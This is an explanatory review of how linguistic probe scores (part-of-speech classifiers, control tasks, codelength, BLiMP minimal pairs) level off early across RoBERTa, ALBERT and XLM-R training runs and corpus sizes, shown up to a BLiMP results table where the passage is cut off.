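# Linguistic probing across training and model size: why the scores level off early and what they leave unexplained

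## What a linguistic probe measures, and what it means for its score to level off

A linguistic probe is a small classifier trained to predict a grammatical or lexical property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that word. When researchers probe one model at many points in its training, or a series of models, the scores usually rise fast and then barely change. Scores on harder tasks, such as question answering, keep rising. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) concluded that other kinds of knowledge probably drive this later improvement, and that explaining it requires looking beyond probes for linguistic features. A stronger version of the inference is that linguistic probes are poor tools for explaining emergent capabilities, which are absent in smaller or less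 trained models and present in larger or longer trained ones (whether they appear abruptly is disputed).

Judging either version takes some care over what the score measures, and over what "flat" means.

### What the probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen (2023), gives the example of "preposterous", which a tokenizer might split into three tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. Each layer mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each vector, so after a few layers the vector for "love" in "they love it" differs from the vector for "love" in "a great love". These vectors are the model's internal states. The model uses the last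 layer's vectors to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of hidden or upcoming tokens. It typically takes 100,000 to a million updates and uses no labels for nouns and verbs. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in pretraining. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) saved about 62 checkpoints while training RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words.

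The training of a probe is easiest to follow in the part-of-speech version that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used. The labels come from the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 tags. The researcher runs each of the 39,832 training sentences through the language model, whose parameters stay frozen throughout, and stores the vector *h* that one chosen layer produces for each word. (Where the tokenizer has split a word, the researcher has to pick a piece, commonly the last.) The probe multiplies *h* by a matrix *A* with one row per tag, adds a vector *b*, and converts the 45 resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one:

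$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training changes only *A* and *b*, to raise the probability of the annotators' tag. The researcher then runs the trained probe on sentences that were not used in training and counts how often its most probable tag is correct. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the probe was correct 97.2% of the time.

The probe has to be small for this number to mean anything. With the 768-number vectors of BERT Base, an early model of 110 million parameters, *A* holds about 35,000 numbers. The probe receives one word's vector at a time, without the neighbouring words. If it can distinguish the noun "love" from the verb "love", the difference must already be in the vector, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick out. Information is decodable if a probe can pick it out this way, whether or not the model uses it.

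Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe because the model's vectors change during training. A learning curve of probe scores therefore shows how well a series of separate classifiers did, each on the vectors from its own checkpoint.

### Labels, and a test that trains no classifier

Part of speech is one of the simplest label sets in common use. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) assembled eight kinds of probing task that many later studies reuse. In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", a part-of-speech probe should label "brand" a noun, and a constituent probe should label "is a global brand" a verb phrase. A dependency probe receives a word and the word it depends on, and names the relation between them. In "Atmosphere is always fun", it should label "atmosphere" the subject of "fun". A semantic-role probe labels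 who does what to whom, so in "Mary pushed John" it should label Mary as the pusher. In all eight kinds of task, the probe receives whole spans of words and may use a weighted mixture of all the layers instead of a single one.

The suite also contains Winograd sentences, where working out what a pronoun refers to takes some common sense. An average over the whole suite therefore measures some common sense as well as grammar, which matters when someone reports that "linguistic" scores have stopped rising.

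*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses two further labels, lemma and inflection. A word's lemma is its dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". Its inflection is its grammatical form, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped".

A minimal-pair test measures grammatical knowledge without examining the model's internals. It checks which of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, the model gives the higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard English set, with 67 groups of 1,000 pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The score is the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. For a model that predicts upcoming tokens, a sentence's log-probability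 is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For a model like RoBERTa, testers hide one word at a time and combine the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes probes, which test for a mechanism in the internal states, from minimal-pair tests, which record an outcome. A minimal-pair test requires no training, so its score cannot come from what a classifier has learned. Liu and colleagues call both methods "probes", so readers have to check which one their statements about "linguistic probes" refer to.

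BLiMP's practical ceiling is below 100%, since individual human raters agreed with its labels 88.6% of the time and the majority vote of twenty raters agreed 96.4% of the time. A program generated the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that an odd sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in its grammatical and ungrammatical versions, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. That answers the complaint about implausible meanings, but the lack of variety could still let a model score well on a phenomenon it handles badly in ordinary text.

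### How much of the score belongs to the probe

With close to a million labelled words to train on, a probe can simply memorise which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to find out how much memorising it can do. A control task assigns every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. No linguistic regularity connects the words to their tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and remembering the arbitrary label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

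$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the MLP could have learned nearly any labelling of the vocabulary.

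In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that MLP probes scored far above linear ones, and on some tasks close to the best score, even when RoBERTa's parameters were still random. A learning curve that starts near the best score will look flat whatever happens in training. Their main experiments used only linear probes.

Selectivity has become a standard baseline, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as one. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a serious objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in a control task. The best possible model for a control task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. So the control task differs from the real task both in having arbitrary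 tags and in never requiring context.

Li and Subramani's linear probes recover English lemmas from early layers with accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0, but selectivity is close to zero, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. They take the lemma result as a sign that the probes rely mostly on surface correlations. That seems right, but the method nearly guarantees low selectivity for lemmas. The form "walked" nearly always has the lemma "walk", so a probe can do the lemma task mostly by recognising the word and recalling its label. The control task works the same way, so subtracting its accuracy can leave a score near zero even when the lemma information is present.

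### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's internal states. Information that is easy to extract yields a short code. In their account Alice has both the vectors *x* and the labels *y*, while Bob has only the vectors. They agree in advance on the design of the probe, its random starting point and its training procedure, and Alice then sends the labels in blocks:

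$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

The term before the minus sign is the number of bits needed to send the first block of labels. Bob has no trained probe yet, so each of the first *t*₁ labels takes the full log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. With 45 tags, that is about 5.5 bits per word.

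The sum covers everything after that. Once block *i* has arrived, Alice and Bob each train the same probe, with parameters θᵢ, on all the labels sent so far. Alice uses it to encode the next block, items *t*ᵢ+1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁. The number of bits needed for each label is minus log₂ of the probability the probe gave the correct answer. This is one bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.014 bits at 0.99, and 6.6 bits at 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits to the total. *S* is the number of blocks.

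Voita and Titov divide the data into eleven blocks. The first contains a thousandth of the examples, and each later block ends about twice as far into the dataset as the one before, until all the data has been sent. If a probe does well after a few thousand examples, the middle blocks take few bits to send, so the total is lower when the information is easy to find. But the last block holds half of all the labels, so the total still depends heavily on the performance of a well-trained probe.

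They applied this to part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. In the table, selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Selectivity (points) | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
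| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

The word vectors at layer 0 contain no information from the surrounding sentence. A probe gets 93.7% of the tags right from these vectors, so context adds less than four points. The same probe is even more accurate on the random labels, so accuracy alone would suggest that layer 0 encodes them better than the real tags. Codelength corrects this, since the real tags take 173 kilobits to encode and the random labels take 302.

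Layers 1 and 2 are harder to rank because their accuracies differ by only 0.2 points. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, as Hewitt and Liang had also found with linear probes, but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. Since the choice of measure can reverse the order of two layers in one finished model, it could also change whether a late checkpoint looks better than an early one. Codelength has a practical advantage because it stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

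### Level as what increases?

Saturation means that a score stops rising while the number of training updates, the amount of training data or the size of the model keeps growing, depending on the study. Liu and colleagues follow a single model through its training updates. Zhang and colleagues compare separate RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. Li and Subramani compare finished models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters.

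A plateau along one of these axes does not imply a plateau along the others, and the axes are hard to vary separately. In Liu and colleagues' run, one pass through the training text took 360,851 of the million updates. More updates therefore also meant more new text for roughly the first third of the run, but afterwards the model was repeating text it had already processed. Zhang and colleagues vary the amount of distinct text, but their smaller models also stopped training early, so the number of updates also varied.

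Parameter counts are worse in this respect. From BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, both in Li and Subramani's set, the parameter count grows about seventyfold, the training text grows more than a thousandfold, and the architecture changes. Comparisons within a model family are cleaner. The three GPT-2 models in the set range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters but were trained on the same amount of text, and the two sizes of Qwen2.5 were each trained on 18 trillion tokens.

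Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a score has leveled off. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports BLiMP differences of a few points between training recipes. These differences are smaller than the variation among checkpoints of a single run, so the paper averages over checkpoints. Such variation could hide a two-point rise or fall late in training, so comparing one checkpoint from each end of a curve isn't enough to show that the curve is flat.

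A plateau that remains after averaging can still come from the model, the probe or the labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) treats early saturation as a fixed feature of probe accuracy itself and uses a different measure to look for change.

### Two meanings of "97% learned"

Studies of learning speed often report when a model gets close to its best score. Liu and colleagues measure this as the number of updates needed to reach 97% of the maximum performance across all checkpoints. A page later, they report that 97% of the *improvement* on their classifier-based probes occurs within 20% of the updates. The two quantities differ whenever the score starts above zero, as probe scores nearly always do.

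An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 80% before pretraining and 97% at the end.

- 97% of the maximum is 0.97 × 97%, or 94.1%. The score has then risen 14.1 of its 17 points, which is 83% of the improvement.
- 97% of the improvement is 80% plus 0.97 × 17 points, or 96.5%.

At 94.1% accuracy the probe makes 5.9 errors per hundred words, almost twice the 3 it will make at the end. Under the definition based on the maximum, the model has "learned 97%" by then, though a sixth of the improvement is still to come. This definition overstates progress at early checkpoints more when the starting accuracy is higher.

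A probe can score high before the model has been trained. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe on Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model with many public checkpoints, reaches an accuracy of 0.928 on a task about indirect objects while the model's parameters are still random. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, this score is already more than 90% of any maximum the probe could reach.

Zhang and colleagues count in shares of the improvement, so their percentages cannot be set beside Liu and colleagues' thresholds without going back to the raw scores. Their graphs call for a different caution. To draw tasks with different scales on one axis they apply min-max normalisation:

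$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The worst model on a task, usually one with random parameters, gets a normalised score of 0. The best, usually the RoBERTa trained on 30 billion words, gets 1, even if its accuracy is low. In another invented example, the worst model scores 60%, a middling one 80% and the best 85%. Their normalised scores are 0, 0.8 and 1, so the curve reaches the top of the graph even though the best model is 15 points short of perfect accuracy. If someone then trains a model that scores 95%, the old best drops to 0.71, and the curve that had looked nearly complete now ends well below the top.

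Normalisation also stretches small differences, so a task on which all the models score within two points of each other fills the same height as one on which they differ by forty. It does not create the early rise, because rescaling preserves the order of the models and the relative size of the steps between them. But a normalised curve near 1 shows only that a model is close to the best one in the comparison. Seeing how far that best model could still improve requires the unnormalised scores, which Zhang and colleagues print in an appendix. They left their BLiMP results in plain accuracy, so the gap to human agreement is visible there.

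## RoBERTa probed at 62 points of one training run

Most early probing studies examined finished models, so they could report what a model had learned but not when. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch and ran the same tests on every saved checkpoint. They chose the base size, with 125 million parameters, because of their computing budget. The run lasted a million updates and took about 15 days on eight TPU cores. The training text was 46 billion tokens from books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories. They saved a checkpoint every 20,000 updates, and more often during the first 12,800.

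Their model differs from the released RoBERTa. They used smaller batches (256 sequences instead of 2,048), replaced one news corpus with a similar one, and hid the same words each time the model saw a given sentence. The released model did noticeably better on some tests, and the authors suspect these changes are the reason. They expected the changes to have little effect on the order in which the model learned things.

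### Five packages of tests

The tests came from five existing packages.

| Package | What a typical item involves | Course over the run |
|---|---|---|
| LKT | Label a word, or the relation between two words | Rises fast, then flat |
| BLiMP | Score "These casseroles disgust Kayla" above "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | Rises fast on most phenomena, more slowly on some |
| LAMA | Fill the blank in "You can use ___ to bathe your dog" with exactly the right word | Mostly slow, with large differences between tests |
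| CAT | Score "Money can be used for buying cars" above the same sentence with "stars" | Mostly slow, with some scores falling |
| oLMpics | Choose among two to five words, such as "never" or "often" for "A chicken ___ has horns" | Mostly unlearned or unstable |

Only LKT trains a classifier, a linear one whose input is a learned mixture of the vectors from all the layers. The other four packages use the model's own predictions of hidden words.

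Liu and colleagues compared the scores with four baselines. Random guessing gives the lowest score to expect on a multiple-choice test. For LKT, they also trained the same classifier on fixed random vectors, one per word, to measure how well it does by memorising each word's usual label. They repeated this with GloVe, an older set of vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The released RoBERTa gives the best score they could expect.

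Liu and colleagues kept the LKT classifiers linear because non-linear ones had scored high on an untrained RoBERTa in the pilot. Pimentel and colleagues had argued that a model computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. On that view, pretraining adds no linguistic information. Liu and colleagues reply that pretraining changes how easily a simple classifier can extract the information, and that non-linear probes cannot explain why later checkpoints do better on other tasks. This seems a fair answer, but it also means the LKT learning curves depend on the choice of classifier.

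### Which scores leveled off, and by what measure

The average LKT score reached the 97% mark within 20% of the updates, with little variation between its tasks. Several BLiMP phenomena, including irregular verb forms and subject-verb agreement, reached it as fast or faster, but others took longer, and the BLiMP average reached it at 36%. Most of the factual and commonsense tests took more than half the run. In this group, scores on Winograd sentences and on a test of argument reasoning fluctuated or fell, and the model hardly learned the biographical facts in one LAMA test, Google RE.

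The 20% almost certainly refers to reaching 97% of the maximum LKT score, although Liu and colleagues write 97% of the "improvement". Elsewhere in the paper, they compare the same figure with the times taken to reach 97% of the best performance.

That measure makes facts look slower to learn relative to grammar. A LAMA answer counts only if the model ranks the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, so an untrained model scores about zero, and 97% of the maximum is nearly the same as 97% of the improvement. A linear probe starts much higher. If its score rose from 70% to 95%, to use invented numbers, it would reach 97% of its maximum after about 89% of its improvement. Even if both scores approached their final values at the same exponential rate, the factual test would appear to take 1.6 times as long, or 32% of the run instead of 20%. This effect would not explain the tests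 that needed more than half of the run.

BLiMP and CAT both compare whole-sentence scores computed in the same way, and neither trains a classifier. RoBERTa still learned most CAT tests more slowly than BLiMP. Because the scoring method is the same, this is better evidence for the order of learning than the contrast between LKT and LAMA.

"Early" is also relative to the length of the run. After 200,000 updates, the model had processed about 25 billion tokens. This was 20% of the way through the run, but it would have been 40% if training had stopped at 500,000 updates with the same curve. According to a footnote, the training and validation loss in a pilot study, which measures errors in predicting hidden words, began to flatten at 50,000 updates, or 5% of the run. The grammar scores therefore leveled off somewhat after the loss began to flatten, and the commonsense scores kept rising while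 the loss was changing slowly. One possible reason is that the loss averages over all hidden words, many of them easy to guess, so progress on a few hard ones barely changes it.

### Reasoning that never arrived

The oLMpics results limit what we can conclude from the run about emergent capabilities. On Object Comparison, where the model picks a word to complete a comparison of two objects' sizes, it ended no better than random guessing. On Always Never, the chicken-and-horns test, the model scored highest before training began and mostly declined from there. The 97% measure therefore counts this task as learned at update zero. On Antonym Negation, which includes choosing "not" over "really" in "It was ___ hot, it was really cold", the score rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half, and rose again near the end.

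The model improved at naming a category that covers two things, such as a ferry and a floatplane, and improved slightly at questions that require combining several pieces of information. But it never acquired most of the reasoning abilities tested in the package. In this run, the model learned grammar before most facts and commonsense. No reasoning ability appeared late in training, so the run can't be used to test whether a flat grammar score could explain one.

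### Fine-tuning the same checkpoints

People mostly used RoBERTa by fine-tuning it, which means training the whole model further on labelled examples of one task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of their checkpoints on eight benchmarks to find out whether the benchmark scores changed over training in the same way as the probe scores.

RoBERTa reached 97% of its best score on CoLA, in which it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, within 16% of pretraining. Scores on this grammar benchmark therefore rose about as quickly as those on the grammar probes. SST-2, in which the model judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, took 32%. The next group was two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and WNLI), a paraphrase test, and SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. ReCoRD, a reading test designed to require more common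 sense, came later. The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to, came last and was slower than every probe package.

The authors infer from this that during pretraining the model keeps learning something that helps with WSC and that none of their probes test. The claim covers all five packages, including the commonsense ones, so it is not specific to linguistic probes.

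The WNLI result weakens the case that WSC was late only because commonsense knowledge arrives late. WNLI recasts the Winograd problem as a question about whether one sentence follows from another, so it should have been about as late, but it landed in the middle group. The format of the task, or noise, must account for part of the difference. The curve is coarse, with only fourteen checkpoints, and the researchers could not tune the fine-tuning settings separately for each one. The MNLI score even dropped towards the end of pretraining.

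### Changing the text

Five further runs tested whether the order depended on the training corpus. Three of them each used about 12 GB of text from one source, either Wikipedia, news or stories. Grammar came first in all three, though the final scores differed. LKT scores varied less than BLiMP scores, probably because the LKT classifier gets extra training on the labelled data and can compensate for a weaker model. Factual scores varied most. The model trained on stories learned facts very slowly, which is unsurprising since three of the four LAMA tests draw on Wikipedia. Surprisingly, it also did worst on commonsense, although researchers often use stories to study commonsense.

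To test the effect of corpus size, Liu and colleagues compared 4 GB of Wikipedia, all 12 GB of it, and a 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories. The order of learning was again the same. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia did not substantially improve scores in any category, even on facts taken from Wikipedia, whereas the model trained on the mixture learned faster and reached better final scores. They suggest that diversity may matter more than quantity. That is plausible, but the mixture was also the largest corpus, and they did not train on 36 GB from a single source to separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

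These runs reveal little about how much text a model needs to learn grammar. Even 4 GB is about 900 million tokens, and a million updates would take the model through it roughly 140 times. Zhang and colleagues address that question with models trained on as little as a million words.

### An earlier verdict against probes

Two years earlier, in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) had judged classifier probes "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". They trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Training took 50 passes over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia, and they took measurements after each pass. The probes' scores stayed nearly level throughout, although the model's vectors kept changing and its predictions kept improving.

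Some of that flatness may come from the experiment's design. The first measurement came after a full pass through the corpus, so the curve would not show any rise during the first 227 million tokens. The classifier also contained a non-linear step, and the RoBERTa pilot suggests that such classifiers score high very early in training.

Their alternative was to train a second network to predict tags, and then to measure how similar its vectors were to the language model's on the same text. The method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first discards the dimensions in which the vectors barely vary, keeping 99% of the variance. This leaves a matrix *A′* for the language model and *B′* for the tagger. It then looks for the weightings *w* and *v* that make the two correlate as strongly as possible:

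$$r = \frac{\langle w^{\top}A',\; v^{\top}B' \rangle}{\lVert w^{\top}A' \rVert \,\lVert v^{\top}B' \rVert}$$

The procedure finds several such pairs of directions. High correlations suggest that the two networks encode similar information. The practical ceiling was about 0.64, the similarity between two language models that differed only in their random starting points.

By this measure, the two recurrent layers were most similar to a part-of-speech tagger. They were least similar to a network that had learned which of 100 Wikipedia articles each word came from, and this similarity rose during training and took the longest to settle. So this measure of linguistic information changed during training, even though the model's classifier scores hardly moved.

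However, SVCCA results also depend on which word's tag is used. The results above use the tag of the *next* word, which the model is trying to predict. When Saphra and Lopez used the tag of the current word, as most probing studies do, similarity to the part-of-speech tagger fell sharply, and that tagger no longer consistently led.

### ALBERT and the disagreement over facts

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) did a similar study, *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, at about the same time as Liu and colleagues. They trained ALBERT, a BERT variant with only 12 million parameters because its layers share them, for a million updates on 16 GB of text. With linear probes on layer 8 of 12, scores for parts of speech and constituents rose steeply for the first 100,000 updates and then stopped improving. Semantic-role scores peaked at around 150,000 updates and then declined slightly. Probe scores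 for BERT and ELECTRA, which is trained on a different task, also rose quickly and then leveled off or fell slightly.

ALBERT may still encode who did what to whom despite the decline. Each of these probes receives vectors from a single layer, so its score also falls if the information becomes easier to extract from another layer. LKT mixes all the layers and would be less sensitive to such a shift.

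Performance after fine-tuning leveled off early too. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, ALBERT scored 80.23 after 250,000 updates and 81.50 after a million. The last three quarters of training added 1.27 points, and the few tasks that clearly benefited included tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the tasks had nearly stopped improving, as the probe scores had, so the usual contrast between flat probe scores and steadily improving tasks is less clear in this model.

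The two studies appear to disagree about factual knowledge. Chiang and colleagues report in the abstract of their ALBERT paper that world knowledge does not generally improve during pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that it does, and attribute the difference to their wider choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues used only part of T-REx, a set of facts on which RoBERTa's scores also leveled off quickly. But RoBERTa's scores on SQuAD facts and on the everyday knowledge in ConceptNet kept rising.

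The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Chiang and colleagues also found that ALBERT generally gains world knowledge, while continually replacing some of it. It learned which company makes a product and retained that knowledge. It completed "Hamburg airport is named after ___" correctly after 200,000 updates, but not after 100,000, 500,000 or a million. They infer that the model partly forgets facts from text it has not seen recently. *LMEnt* (2025), which studied a different model, fits both accounts. It reports that the model gained and lost facts throughout pretraining, with the highest percentage learned in the last 20,000 updates. The total number of facts a model knows can rise while it loses individual ones, and whether a curve looks flat depends on which facts are tested.

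### Probe scores and the loss

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model has to rediscover linguistic structure to predict words well. The early levelling off of grammar scores might suggest that it doesn't, and that grammar is only a by-product of pretraining. They deleted growing shares of the parameters of several models, retrained what remained, and compared the increase in loss with the drop in probe scores. RoBERTa lost little predictive performance until they had removed about 60% of its parameters. In most cases, loss and probe scores got worse together. Part-of-speech scores fell more slowly than constituent scores.

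The correlation was weaker among models with low loss, which are the most relevant to the late stages of training. In CoVe, an older model built from a translation system, it disappeared among the low-loss versions. Nikoulina and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their main finding, and some of CoVe's word vectors were exempt from pruning, which helps maintain its scores on simple tasks. Still, a correlation found across good and badly damaged models may not hold between a good model and a slightly better one.

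They also offer a theorem about what happens when a vector loses all its information on a set of linguistic labels *T*:

$$\ell(W_i,\tilde{x}_i)-\ell(W_i,x_i)\;\gtrsim\;H[W_{1:n}]\cdot\rho+c, \qquad \rho=\frac{I[T;W_{1:n}]}{H[W_{1:n}]}$$

The left side is the increase in loss on word *Wᵢ* when the stripped vector *x̃ᵢ* replaces the original *xᵢ*. *H* is the amount of information in the sentence, *I* is the amount it shares with the labels, and *c* is a constant. So ρ is the fraction of the sentence's information that the labels carry. A vector with no information about the labels can hold at most the remaining fraction, 1 − ρ, so a larger ρ leaves less information for predicting the word.

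The theorem applies only if ρ is greater than 1 − σ, where σ is the fraction of the whole sentence's information that the vector shares with its word. In a sentence of twenty words, one word might account for a tenth of the information, so the labels would have to carry more than nine tenths. Part-of-speech tags carry far less than that, which makes the experiments more persuasive than the proof. Removing real tags from BERT's vectors, as well as artificial sets made by merging the rarest tags step by step, reportedly increased the loss with ρ as predicted. This supports the view that models need linguistic information to predict words, which is compatible with their learning nearly all of it early.

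The same paper probes the checkpoints of a RoBERTa model trained on the much smaller WikiText-103 corpus. Its best checkpoint came after about 450 passes through the text. Scores for parts of speech and sentence structure peaked within 30 to 60 passes, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. In the larger RoBERTa run, named entities were part of LKT, and their scores leveled off with the rest. Linguistic tasks therefore don't all level off together, at least when the corpus is small.

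Later work has mostly found the same general order. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that models acquire skills in a broadly consistent order across random seeds, model families and mixtures of training text. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Pythia and OLMo 3 models, the preference for correct word forms leveled off long before word vectors stopped changing. For Pythia, the first plateau began after 1 to 10 billion tokens and the second after more than 100 billion. The researchers interpret the second plateau as semantic maturity, but they measure it by similarity to the final checkpoint. That similarity will rise as long as the parameters keep changing, whether or not the model is learning about meaning.

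### When the final layer gets worse

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained the base version of XLM-R, a model for 100 languages, and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million updates. Linear probes on the final layer showed the same early rise. In every language they tested, a probe that detects which pairs of words are grammatically linked reached 98% of its best accuracy by 20,000 updates, little more than 1% of the run. Judging whether one sentence follows from another took more than 100,000 updates to reach that level in most languages.

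After that, many of the final-layer scores fell, while the model's predictions of hidden text kept improving in every language. Blevins and colleagues checked the other layers for a subset of languages and found that lower layers were often still improving. By the end of training, the best inner layer scored on average 7.59 points higher than the final layer at naming the grammatical relation between two words. Much of the information had become easier to extract from lower layers, so probing only the final layer could have given the false impression that the model was forgetting grammar. The ALBERT decline may have a similar explanation, though Chiang and colleagues did not test for it directly.

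Probe accuracy also leveled off much later when Blevins and colleagues trained the probes on labels in one language and tested them in another. The model took 115,000 updates on average to reach 98% of its best accuracy at detecting linked words, and 200,000 for part-of-speech tagging. The checkpoints and kinds of label were the same as in the single-language tests, so the early plateau in those tests partly reflects how little the classifier has to generalise.

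## RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 30 billion words

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published their comparison of models trained on different amounts of text, and they revised it in 2021. It was the first study to explicitly draw the inference about linguistic probes.

### Sixteen models

Twelve of the models are the MiniBERTas, versions of RoBERTa that Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained from scratch for *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained 25 models on each of three corpora, of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million words, and 10 models on a billion words, varying the settings from run to run. For each corpus size, they kept the three models with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity measures prediction error, and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

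Zhang and colleagues added the released RoBERTa-base, trained on 160 GB of text (an estimated 30 billion words). As baselines, they used three copies of RoBERTa-base with random parameters.

The 2020 version has four measures:

- classifier probes on ten labelling tasks from Tenney and colleagues' suite;
- codelength on the same tasks;
- BLiMP;
- scores after fine-tuning on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

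The 2021 version adds LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test of facts.

The probes were MLPs, which Liu and colleagues had avoided because they scored high even on an untrained RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues defend them by arguing that any improvement over the untrained baseline must come from the model's vectors. That holds for the differences between models, but a powerful probe also leaves less room for improvement, which the min-max normalised graphs hide. *The MiniBERTas* (2020), an earlier post by the same group, gives two of the raw differences. A model trained on 1 million words scored only 7.1 points below RoBERTa-base at naming the grammatical relation between two words, but 24.3 points below at classifying how two nouns relate in meaning.

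### Most of the probe improvement comes before 20 million words

To estimate how quickly each score rises, Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential learning curve:

$$E(P_n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\, e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the corpus, *P*₀ is the score before training, and *P*∞ is the level the curve approaches as the corpus grows. The coefficients α and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. The attainable improvement is *P*∞ minus *P*₀, and a model has achieved 90% of it when the exponential term falls to 0.1.

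For the average of the ten tasks, this happened with fewer than 20 million words. About 10 million were enough for the three syntactic tasks (parts of speech, dependencies and constituents), while scores on the semantic tasks were still rising slightly after 100 million. Codelength changed in nearly the same way. The 2020 version used a logistic curve instead and gave the same estimates.

No model in the study was trained on 20 million words, so this figure is interpolated between the models trained on 10 million and 100 million. On most probing tasks, scores improved fastest at around 1 million words, measured per tenfold increase in text rather than per additional word. The type of curve used here always rises fastest when 63% of the attainable improvement is complete. A curve that passes 63% at 1 million words and 90% at 20 million would pass 97% at 100 million, so it would look almost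 flat from there on.

### BLiMP, phenomenon by phenomenon

Zhang and colleagues report that RoBERTa trained on 100 million words scores within 9 points of human raters on BLiMP, and that more text adds only 6 points. These numbers match the best of the three 100-million-word models. Averaged over all three, the gap to humans is 10.2 points and more text adds 7.0, closing more than two thirds of it.

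The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at each corpus size, and the accuracy of the single RoBERTa-base model, as percentages.

| Phenomenon | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B | 30B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
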